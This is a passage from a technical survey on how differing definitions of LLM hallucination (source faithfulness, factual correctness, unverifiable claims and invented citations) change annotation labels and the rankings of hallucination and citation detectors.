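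Whether true additions count as hallucinations is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that 29 of 100 answers have a marked span, as in the real data, and that 10 of the 29 contain only true additions while the other 19 contain a falsehood. A perfect entailment checker flags all 29, so its F1 is 1.00 on the strict labels, which count true additions, and 0.79 on the lenient ones, which don't. A perfect fact-checker flags only the 19, so its F1 is 0.79 on the strict labels and 1.00 on the lenient ones. Real detectors make many other mistakes, which could hide the difference or enlarge it.

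Even the lenient labels don't measure factual correctness. The flag means only that a span may be true. The annotators also had no reason to mark a false statement that a response copied correctly from its source, so neither set labels it a hallucination.

A second flag, *due_to_null*, lets users undo another labeling choice. Some fields in the business records are empty, and models often treated an empty field for outdoor seating or Wi-Fi as "no". Niu and colleagues labeled this as baseless information. In the business descriptions, GPT-4 had 0.27 hallucinated spans per hundred words and GPT-3.5 had 0.18. Without the spans due to empty fields, the figures would be about 0.11 and 0.15, giving GPT-4 the lower rate.

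### The true but unsupported claim

The faithfulness and factuality definitions conflict most directly over a claim that is correct but absent from the source. Such a claim is a hallucination only under the faithfulness definition.

Part of the case for flagging unsupported claims even when they are true is statistical. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic errors, which add information not in the source, were also false, so a detector that flagged every addition would rarely have discarded anything useful. That figure comes from 2020 models, while the models in RAGTruth date from 2023. Newer models know more, so a larger share of their additions is probably true, which weakens this argument.

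A better argument is that a statement in a summary implies that the source says the same. If a summary of a report includes "the company lost two contracts" and the report does not, the summary misrepresents the report, even if the company did lose the contracts. Readers who check the report will not find the claim, and they cannot tell whether the model learned it in training or made it up.

Supporters of the factuality view can answer that people often add background when they summarize. The annotators found extrinsic material in 73.1% of the human-written BBC summaries, a higher share than for any of the four models. That figure overstates how often people do this, because each "summary" was really the article's introductory sentence, which the journalist never meant to base on the rest. Maynez and colleagues still accept additions that are true and improve the summary, such as context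 in a sports report or explanations suited to a particular audience. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise accepts that correct additions could improve summaries.

The choice should depend on what the reader will do with the text. The faithfulness view suits minutes, witness statements, contract summaries and medical notes, because readers rely on them as a record of something else. It also suits a company that wants its chatbot to state only company policy. But true information from outside the source usually helps a student who asks about an article, or someone who asks a search assistant a question about the world, and a detector that flags every addition would hide it. An assistant could serve both kinds of reader by marking which sentences come from the source, but this would not improve its score on a dataset with one yes-or-no label per answer.

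Under this definition, an output that repeats a mistake in its source is not a hallucination. This works for a lawyer summarizing a witness statement, who needs the date the witness gave even if it is wrong. But a patient who asks about a dose needs the correct one, whatever the retrieved leaflet says. A detector can therefore match every faithfulness label and still let a dangerous answer through.

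The two definitions can also favor different models. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of 15 models, at 76.4%, on the questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that models answer from memory. But Vectara measured a hallucination rate of 13.6% in Gemini 3 Pro's summaries, which kept the model out of Vectara's top 25. The tasks also differ, so these results can't show how much of the contrast comes from the definitions.

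### Inference or invention

A faithfulness checker doesn't need to know everything about the world, but it must decide what the source text implies. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Ehud Reiter (2025) discusses software that summarizes consultations between doctors and patients. The summaries can contain statements that the consultation makes likely but not certain. Reiter asks whether these are hallucinations and leaves the question open.

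In a comment under Reiter's post, a reader points out that if a patient's notes list type 1 diabetes, a summary may add that the patient depends on insulin, because this follows from the diagnosis. If the notes list type 2, the same addition is a hallucination unless they mention insulin, because many people with type 2 diabetes don't take it. Only someone who knows some medicine can tell these cases apart. The comment also lists unwritten assumptions, such as that a patient has two arms, which are safe unless the record shows otherwise. Judging support therefore takes some knowledge of the world, though much less than judging truth does.

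The same problem arises outside medicine. One claim in the training data for *MiniCheck* is that a woman lived with and later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge, a Scottish village. The document says only that the couple lived there after they married. A reader could reasonably infer that they also married there, but the text doesn't establish it. A strict annotator would mark the claim as unsupported, while a relaxed one might not. Strict labels therefore favor detectors that require explicit evidence over those that accept inferences an ordinary reader would make, and relaxed labels do the reverse.

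Reiter also gives an example where every statement is true but the text misleads. A basketball report says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. A detector that checks each claim separately against the game's statistics will find no error, because the false impression comes from how the sentences fit together. The report would therefore count as hallucinated for Reiter but not under most claim-by-claim rules.

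Reiter also objects to the yes-or-no label. A summary that wrongly says the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong treatment, while one that wrongly says the patient's wife was vomiting probably does no harm. Both errors are unsupported claims, so a detector that catches only the error about the wife scores as well as one that catches only the error about the patient, though a hospital would prefer the second detector.

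### Which detectors should do well

Entailment models suit this definition because they test nearly the same relation that the annotators judged. *MiniCheck* describes checking a summary against its document as a plain case of textual entailment. But a strict entailment model may reject everyday inferences that a lenient annotator accepts, and an annotator as strict as those of RAGTruth may reject some that the model accepts. Entailment models also usually process long documents in pieces, so they can miss support spread across two distant passages.

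Maynez and colleagues tested one entailment model and five other automatic measures against both kinds of label on their BBC summaries. They report the strength of the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the human judgments:

| Measure | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning) | 0.190 | 0.116 |
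| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment matches the faithfulness judgments much better than the factual ones, as expected. But changing the definition hardly affects the order of the measures, only separating the two that were tied. A new definition therefore doesn't always produce a new ranking. The order probably held because nearly all the unsupported material was also false, which made the two sets of labels similar, and because none of the six measures looked up evidence about the world. A fact-checker with web access would have gained more from the factual labels.

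A fact-checker is at a disadvantage on faithfulness labels however good its evidence is, as in the *Frankenstein* example. Restricting its search to the designated text would remove the disadvantage but turn the fact-checker into a faithfulness checker.

Detectors that see only the question and the answer cannot check the answer against its source. Suppose a dataset pairs every answer with two documents, one that supports it and one that doesn't. The answer counts as a hallucination only with the second document, but the detector receives the same input both times and has to give the same score. Its AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, however capable the detector is. Such detectors can do better on real datasets because unsupported claims often look different from supported ones. They may be unusually specific, for instance, or come late in the answer. A detector that relies on these signs has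 learned what hallucinations in that dataset tend to look like, and may fail when the documents change.

A detector can identify some unfaithful answers without the source because they contradict themselves. Reiter cites a consultation summary with two statements that can't both be true: that the patient has no family history of bowel issues, and that the patient's father had colon cancer.

Uncertainty-based detectors use the source indirectly, because the model whose probabilities or repeated answers they rely on normally had it in its prompt. Detectors with access to the source don't always do better. In Niu and colleagues' tests, SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer only with other sampled answers, had a higher F1 than a GPT-3.5 judge that read the source but flagged far too many clean responses.

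## Claims that nobody can check

In the *Frankenstein* example, no surviving evidence settles the claim about Shelley's walk. Anyone who builds a dataset with only two labels has to put such a claim with the true ones or with the false ones. A third verdict avoids that choice. Given a body of evidence *E*, a claim *c* is

- supported if E ⊨ c
- contradicted if E ⊨ ¬c
- undecided if neither holds.

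A two-way label can count a claim c as a hallucination whenever the evidence E doesn't support it, 1[E ⊭ c], or only when E contradicts it, 1[E ⊨ ¬c]. The two rules disagree on exactly the claims that E neither supports nor contradicts.

These claims can far outnumber the contradicted ones. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used another model to check claims from them against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. The share of supported claims is therefore about 98% if the undecided ones are excluded, but only 68% if they are included.

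### Is an undecided claim a hallucination?

The argument for counting uncheckable claims as hallucinations is that the model has no basis for them. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) includes unverified statements in its definition of hallucination, such as "When free, Messi enjoys singing songs for his family." A reader can't check this and has no reason to rely on it. If such claims carried no penalty, a model could also improve its score by replacing checkable details with obscure ones that nobody can refute.

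The annotation guidelines in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared test for detectors, count an unsupported claim as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact. They count a wrong answer as only an error if the model expresses uncertainty about it.

The argument against counting uncheckable claims as hallucinations is that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a claim is false. It doesn't show that the model was guessing either, because the model may have learned the fact from a page that the annotators' corpus omits. Saeed and Razniewski note that Wikipedia has a Western skew and covers the Global South thinly, and it had no page for 43% of the subjects their models wrote about. Counting a claim as an error because Wikipedia doesn't cover it would penalize true statements about neglected people and places.

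Each argument is right about some claims, so the label should depend on why the evidence leaves a claim undecided.

### Why the evidence may not settle a claim

**The chosen corpus lacks the evidence.** Min and colleagues found that one of their annotators had wrongly rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul*. Arbore's Wikipedia page doesn't mention this, but the page on *Românul* does. A suitable label for such a claim is "not found", with the name of the corpus and the date of the search, so that someone can check again with more evidence. In *ANAH*, when a sentence seemed unverifiable, Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) searched again in a stretch of text six times as long, and people settled the cases that remained.

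**Some claims are too vague to check.** *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a journal published "a systematic review" on nicotine in 2019. Annotators couldn't settle it because it doesn't identify the review. More evidence would not help, so the right label is "unclear". Sometimes the software that splits an answer into claims causes the vagueness. FActScore's method extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography without saying who "he" was, and it would be a mistake to count that against the model.

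**The sentence states an opinion or a private fact.** "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world" has no agreed test of truth, so it needs a label such as "no factual claim" and should not affect a factuality score. Naming the source can make an opinion checkable. PerplexityAI copied a *Guardian* writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as if it were fact, but if it had attributed the praise to the writer, a reader could have checked the attribution. The claim about Messi's singing is either true or false, but the public record doesn't settle it. "Unverifiable" is the best label for this kind of claim, and the argument that the model could not know is strongest here.

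### Four treatments of one biography

Ji and colleagues built ANAH, a dataset of about 12,000 sentences from answers in English and Chinese. Each sentence has one of four labels: no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or no fact. GPT-4 proposed the labels and people corrected them, agreeing with GPT-4 on 90% of sentences without hallucinations, 84% of contradictory ones and 76% of unverifiable ones.

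Even with a separate label for unverifiable claims, it is hard to separate them from contradicted ones. One ANAH answer includes the claim that the mathematician Omar Khayyam wrote a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The annotation is "contradictory" because the reference lists a work about the quadrant of a circle instead. But the reference says only that Khayyam's surviving works "include" the titles it lists, so a strict reader could call the claim unverifiable.

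Mishra and colleagues' dataset, FAVABench, has three types of contradiction and three other types: invented, subjective and unverifiable. A statement is invented if annotators can establish that something central to it doesn't exist, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick". It is unverifiable if it concerns real things but no retrieved evidence settles it. The distinction is useful because an invented thing makes a claim false, not just doubtful, but it is hard to apply because annotators usually infer that something doesn't exist from a failed search, as with a reference nobody can find. *PFME* (2024) criticizes the invented, subjective and unverifiable types for lacking standard criteria.

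FActScore has no undecided label, so an undecided fact lowers the score as much as a false one. Irrelevant facts also lower it because they stay in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI's score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%.

Song and colleagues' VeriScore filters out opinions, advice and fiction, and scores only claims about events or states that outside sources could confirm. In 93% of comparisons, human raters preferred its lists of claims to those from SAFE, which extracts everything. Some of the claims VeriScore keeps may still lack evidence. It counts claims it can't decide as unsupported, together with those the evidence contradicts.

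An invented biography of a chemist, Clara Voss, shows the effect. We assume that the ANAH annotators have one reference page, which never mentions a Voss prism, while the FAVABench annotators search the web and establish that no such device exists. We also assume that VeriScore's filter removes the claim about a private habit in the biography's last sentence.

| Sentence | Evidence | ANAH | FAVABench | FActScore | VeriScore |
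|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss was born in Bremen | Agrees | Clean | Clean | Supported | Supported |
| Voss studied in Leipzig | Agrees | Clean | Clean | Supported | Supported |
| Voss began teaching in 1930 | Gives 1932 | Contradictory | Entity error | Not supported | Unsupported |
| Voss invented the Voss prism | No such device | Unverifiable | Invented | Not supported | Unsupported |
| Voss spent the summer of 1925 in Oslo | None found | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Not supported | Unsupported |
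| A study praised Voss's method | Too vague to search | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Not supported | Unsupported |
| Voss was the finest teacher of the age | Opinion | No fact | Subjective | Not supported | Removed |
| Voss sang when alone | Private | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Not supported | Removed |
| **Sentences with no error label** | | 3 of 8 (38%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

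ANAH and FAVABench supply labels rather than a score, so their percentages are only for comparison. If we count only the sentences that ANAH labels as supported or contradicted, the same biography scores 2 out of 3, or 67%.

VeriScore's published figure also rewards length. It combines precision *P*, the supported share of the extracted claims, with recall *R*, the number of supported claims divided by a target *K* and capped at 1:

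F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims extracted per response. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still uses VeriScore as its main measure, sets *K* to the median number of supported claims. If a typical response has six claims, four of them supported, the Voss biography scores 0.33 under the first rule and 0.40 under the second.

### What merging does to a detector

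Song and colleagues had people check 320 extracted claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided, including 7 for which the results conflicted. Because so few claims were contradicted, the team merged them with the undecided ones.

Consider two idealized detectors on these 320 claims. A contradiction finder flags only the 9 contradicted claims. A confirmation checker flags all 144 claims that it can't confirm. Their F1 depends entirely on what the dataset's builders do with the undecided claims:

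| Treatment of the 135 undecided claims | Contradiction finder | Confirmation checker |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, merged with the contradicted claims | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Left out | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If merged labels count undecided claims as hallucinations, every claim the contradiction finder flags is a hallucination, but it catches only 9 of 144. If undecided claims count as clean, the confirmation checker catches all 9 hallucinations but raises 135 false alarms. Leaving the undecided claims out gives the two detectors identical scores, although they disagree on 42% of the original claims.

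The two mismatches lower AUROC by different amounts. With ties counted as half, the contradiction finder scores 0.53 under merged labels, barely above chance. The confirmation checker still scores 0.78 when undecided claims count as clean, because it passes all the supported claims.

Real checkers also differ in how readily they confirm a claim. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, compares two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, the two-label entailment model, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, and an LLM judge flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% were flagged by both. The number of "unverifiable" claims in a dataset therefore depends partly on the checker used.

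A design choice may also keep a detector from returning the third verdict, "undecided". Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested an entailment model on 2,035 scientific claims, half of them undecided. They discarded the model's neutral probabilities and rescaled the other two to add up to 1. A claim counted as undecided only if both were below 0.52, and therefore above 0.48. They chose this cut-off using data with no undecided claims. The entailment model's F1, averaged over the three classes, was 0.32, against 0.79 for the best language model. Much of that gap may come from the cut-off rule rather than the model.

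### Scores for each class

Separate scores can reveal weaknesses that a merged score hides. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on ANAH and published its verdicts for each true label. It flagged 408 of the 647 hallucinated sentences in the test set (63%), including 68% of the unverifiable sentences but only 50% of the contradictory ones. The merged figure is closer to the rate for unverifiable sentences because they were more than twice as common.

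The leading detector can also change with the class of claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports F1 by class for 11 methods on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims rather than model outputs. SANCTUARY had the highest F1 on refuted claims (0.83) but scored 0.19 on claims without enough evidence. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had the highest F1 on claims without enough evidence (0.26) and scored 0.70 on refuted claims. Only the class being scored differs between the two comparisons; the claims and the systems' verdicts are the same. Still, 0.26 is a poor score, and the study attributes most of the failures it examined to annotation problems.

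Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, offer closer evidence, from language-model outputs. They compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five cheaper judges that choose between fixed verdicts instead of writing text. Each judge looked for contradictions in one test and for "fabrication" in another. On FAVABench, fabrication covers the invented, unverifiable and subjective types. On HADTest, whose errors GPT-4o inserted, it covers invented entities and false attributions. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated items caught and the share of clean items passed:

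| Judge | FAVABench, contradiction | FAVABench, fabrication | HADTest, contradiction | HADTest, fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | **67.3** | 68.4 | **80.4** | 92.6 |
| jev | 66.6 | **70.6** | 75.0 | 87.3 |
| gpt-6-luna | 65.6 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 86.3 |
| pplx | 65.2 | 63.8 | 76.8 | **94.8** |
| clef | 62.7 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| d1 | 58.4 | 54.9 | 72.8 | 87.6 |

The leader changes within each dataset, but the order stays mostly the same. Kendall's rank correlation between the two tests is 0.73 on FAVABench and 0.60 on HADTest. On FAVABench, the top scores are close and each test has fewer than 400 responses, so the change of leader could be due to chance. The judges' instructions also changed with the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

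The miss rates differ more clearly. On FAVABench, gpt-6-sol missed 17% of the responses with contradictions and 41% of those with fabrications, while jev missed 38% and 25%. The other four judges also missed fabrications more often than contradictions. On HADTest, all six missed fabrications less often. One likely reason is that an invented device inserted by GPT-4o is easier to spot than an unverifiable detail or an overconfident opinion in an ordinary answer. A single "fabrication" score that mixes these cases can't show which of them a detector handles well.

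## Invented citations

Some researchers regard a fabricated citation, a reference to a work that does not exist, as the clearest case of hallucination. Published works leave records in bibliographic indexes, so a checker can look for the title without knowing the subject. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose citations for the large audit in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* because "a cited reference exists or it does not."

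A fabricated citation is a false claim about the world, but a model that copies one from a retrieved journal article is still faithful to that article. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to their journal versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained.

### Four kinds of failure

A citation can fail in four ways, and each needs a different check:

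| Failure | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | A software paper by "The AI Guy" | Search the indexes, then the web |
| The work exists, but some details are wrong | A reference names "A. Jo" as the author of a *Nature* feature by two other people | Compare each field with the record |
| The work exists but does not support the claim | A lawyer cites a real ruling for something the court never held | Read the work |
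| The work was once online, but the link is dead | A web page has gone offline | Search a web archive |

The first two examples come from *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which also describes "chimeric" references that fall between those two failures. These combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One has the correct preprint number for a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but an invented author list and an altered title. İlter counts it as fabricated. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists a legal version as a separate type, in which one case's name appears with another case's reference number.

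Conferences also disagree about such references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares the rules of three large AI conferences. ICML counts a reference as hallucinated only if no document has a title even close to the one cited, so the Self-Refine reference would be an ordinary error under its rules. ICLR also counts references with "egregiously incorrect" details. ACL rejects papers for hallucinated references but doesn't define the term.

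Researchers' definitions of a hallucinated citation vary widely. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated only if its bibliographic information is verifiably fabricated, and accepts an incomplete reference if the rest is correct. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) counts a reference as hallucinated even if only the year is wrong.

Counting dead links as hallucinations can change which model looks better. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents. They called a failed link hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page. OpenAI's research agent had more failed links than Gemini 2.5 Flash (10.1% against 5.4%) but fewer hallucinated ones (3.5% against 4.6%), because most of its failed links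 led to pages that had once existed. The method wrongly counts a failed link as hallucinated if the page was real but the archive never saved it.

### From a reference to a verdict

A full check has four steps. The citation checkers in these studies stop after the third.

1. The tool extracts the reference and splits it into title, authors, venue, year and identifiers, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
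2. It searches bibliographic indexes for similar records. Kim and colleagues' own checker, bibtex-updater, searches three indexes and scores each record 70% on its title and 30% on its authors.
3. It compares the best record with the reference field by field, with some tolerance for abbreviations, initials and small differences in wording. If no record is close enough, it reports that it found nothing.
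4. A person or a model reads the work and decides whether it supports the claim. This is a test of source faithfulness, with the cited work as the designated text.

The tolerance in step 3 can determine whether a tool reports a citation as wrong or invented. Suppose a model cites the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues on semantic entropy. It names the right authors but gives the year as 2023 and the title as "Detecting confabulations in large language models with semantic entropy". The real title has "hallucinations" instead of "confabulations" and "using" instead of "with". Turning one title into the other takes 12 single-character edits, and the longer title has 72 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 12/72, or 83%. A tool that requires 80% similarity finds the paper and reports a wrong title and year, but one that requires 85% finds no match and, if its only verdicts are "real" and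 "invented", reports the paper as invented.

İlter also requires 85% similarity for a match, but labels references between 50% and 85% a "partial match" and reviews them by hand. A looser cut-off would accept some fabricated references. Of the 13 in the study, 8 were partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

Step 1 can cause even larger errors. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to any work. The software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined many DOIs to the text that followed. In November, İlter published a correction based on the papers' source files. Of the 939 citations in the original 17.0%, 652 led to the right work and none turned out to be fabricated. The new count was 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%.

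### How common invented references are

Rates are highest when researchers ask models for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 636 references in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Both models are long out of date. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) gives a range of 18% to 95% across earlier studies, depending on the model and how researchers elicited the references.

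Rates in published papers are much lower, partly because authors catch some of the errors. The largest audits use different definitions. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes one published in *The Lancet*, and *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers conference papers in computational linguistics.

| Study | Sample | What counts as invented | Result |
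|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four archives | No match for the title, beyond the rate before language models | 0.21% to 1.91%, depending on the archive |
| The *Lancet* audit | About 97.1 million biomedical references with an identifier | Details conflict with the identifier's record, and no match for the title | 4,046 references (about 0.004%) |
| İlter | 9,012 references in 50 surveys | No work with that title and those authors, after review by hand | 0.14% |
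| *HalluCitation Matters* | 17,842 papers | No match for the title, after a search by hand | About 300 papers (1.7%) |
| Rao and colleagues | 23,269 links in model answers | Failed link with no archived copy | 3.0% to 13.3%, depending on the model |

Zhao and colleagues' first search found no match for 4.9% of references. Removing non-academic sources and correcting badly extracted titles cut this to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further. Ordinary mistakes also produce references that nobody can find, so they then subtracted the rate of unmatched references before language models were widely used. They estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates a total without identifying which references are invented, so it can't supply labels for testing a detector.

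Two of these studies give very different rates for the same archive, PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that models had invented 0.27% of its references by August 2025, or roughly one reference for every seven papers. The *Lancet* audit found at least one invented reference in only one of every 458 papers in 2025. It covered only references with an identifier, so it could not count invented references without one. Much of the gap may therefore come from the different definitions.

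Legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known source for court filings, a database of decisions in which a court dealt with AI-generated errors. It listed about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill's company blog. These counts don't show what share of filings contain such errors. Besides invented citations, the database includes other invented material and some cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Pfefferkorn notes that its categories include false quotations from real cases and misrepresentations of them.

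### How often checkers accuse real works

Badalova and Mayr tested five lookup tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. All five wrongly flagged many real references:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

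They blame faulty extraction, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. A work can be real and still be missing from the indexes, as 19 references in İlter's study were. The gaps are larger in some fields than in others. When Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater on 152 real biomedical references, the results for 71% of them were inconclusive. Kim and colleagues scored those references as valid, but a tool that treated "not found" as "invented" would have wrongly flagged them all.

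Checking more databases leads a tool to flag more real references if it flags any reference that one of them lacks. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five database searches per reference. It caught 96.7% of the bad references, up from 83.7% without searches, but it also flagged 47.8% of the real ones, up from 41.1%. They recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details contradict a record.

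False alarms matter most when invented references are rare. If 2% of references are invented, a checker that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the real ones will raise about nine flags for each invented reference it finds.

A checker's error rate on one dataset may not hold on another. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses two test sets, one built by altering real references and the other collected from actual papers. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set but 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% of the real references in the first set and 26% in the second.

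### The same verdicts under three definitions

HALLMARK gives direct evidence that the definition can change a ranking. The benchmark has 2,526 references, including 14 types of error. Four of these types describe a real work inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference or leaving out authors. They make up 139 of the 519 bad references in one test set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 checker set-ups on that set under three rules, without changing any verdicts. The scores are Matthews correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing:

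| Checker | All 14 types count as hallucinated | The four types left out | The four types count as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for undecided cases | **0.941** | **0.936** | 0.668 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| bibtex-updater | 0.738 | 0.845 | **0.688** |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |
| DOI lookup | 0.211 | 0.273 | 0.274 |

The combined system ranks first only if flags on real works don't count as errors. It flagged 99% of the real works that were inaccurately described, while bibtex-updater alone flagged 60%, so a stricter definition of invented citations that excludes these works hurts the combined system more.

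Sixteen of the 20 set-ups change rank between the first and last columns. Most move only a little, and Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published scores, is 0.94. The choice of definition matters more for identifying the best checker than for telling good checkers from bad ones. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so the results may favor both systems that use it. The two Claude models working alone also swap order in the last column, but they differ there by only 0.004.

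### Lookup tools and general detectors

HALLMARK also compares lookup tools with LLM judges that have no search tools. On its main development set, a tool that checked only whether the DOI worked caught 21.8% of bad references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% and wrongly flagged 16.1%. bibtex-updater, which searches more widely than the DOI checker, caught 82.0% and wrongly flagged 5.1%. Adding Sonnet with search tools for the undecided cases raised the catch rate to 99.0% and lowered the false alarm rate to 3.7%.

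A lookup tool thus has an advantage only if it checks the fields that the labels cover. Hallucinator, which relies on titles and authors, caught 29 of Badalova and Mayr's 33 problem references. It caught only 24.5% of the hallucinated references in clean bibliography files from Li and colleagues, who also count a wrong year, venue or DOI as a hallucination. GPT-5.5 caught 96.7% of the same references. Hallucinator cannot catch a wrong year because it ignores years, but other differences between the two datasets may also have lowered its score.

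Without a search tool, LLM judges depend on what they learned in training, and many treat an unfamiliar paper as fake. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in HALLMARK's main development set, which are mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025.

Kim and colleagues did not test uncertainty-based detectors or probes. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* offers some evidence on detection without lookup, from 69,557 citations by ten models. A classifier that saw only the text of each reference reached an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on references from models not included in its training data. Accuracy also rose with agreement between models, from 16.5% to 95.6% for references that at least three models gave. These results don't show how the same methods would compare with a lookup tool.

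Such a classifier may also learn how a dataset was made. Kim and colleagues trained one on surface features, such as title length and which fields were present. It caught 46.8% of HALLMARK's bad references and wrongly flagged 4.5% of real ones, although it could not check whether a work exists.

A citation lookup tool has nothing to search for in an ordinary false claim. The claim that coughing can stop a heart attack contains no title, author or DOI, so the tool returns the same empty result as it does for a true sentence without a citation. It detects none of the false claims in a dataset of this kind, and its AUROC is 0.5.

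In a mixed dataset, the ranking depends on how many of the hallucinations are invented references. If they make up 5%, a perfect lookup tool has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. A mediocre judge with a precision and recall of 0.70 has an F1 of 0.70. The lookup tool overtakes it only if invented references make up more than about 54% of the hallucinations. The tool would still miss the claim about coughing if a real medical paper were attached to it, because it would find the paper and pass the reference.

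## One definition for every task, or a separate name for each error

The term "hallucination" is used for false claims, unsupported additions and invented references, but researchers disagree over whether it should cover them all. Some want one definition broad enough for every task. Others accept the many definitions but treat each score as specific to the dataset that produced it. Still others prefer to drop the broad category and detect each narrow type of error separately.

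The inconsistent definitions they are reacting to are well documented. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) searched medical, computing and general research databases for definitions of the term and, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), found no consistent usage across fourteen databases. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 evaluations in which people judged hallucinations. Most compared the output with its input, only 7 used outside knowledge, and for 11 the reviewers couldn't tell what the judges had used. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summarization, which partly explains why most relied on the input.

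Kim and colleagues, who re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods, also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

### A reference world for every task

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) begins with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies open questions might not. Liu and colleagues want both to define hallucination as inaccurate world modeling that the user can observe, and to state which world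 they are checking against.

An evaluation has to specify three things:

- The reference world *W* is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page. It includes rules about which states are possible.
- The view *V* is the part of that world the model can see.
- The conflict policy *P* determines which source wins when two disagree.

Together, *W* and *P* give a truth function *T*, which marks each claim true, false or unknown. In the notation used earlier, with *x* as the input and *a* as the answer:

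y_world(a) = 1[ ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = false ]

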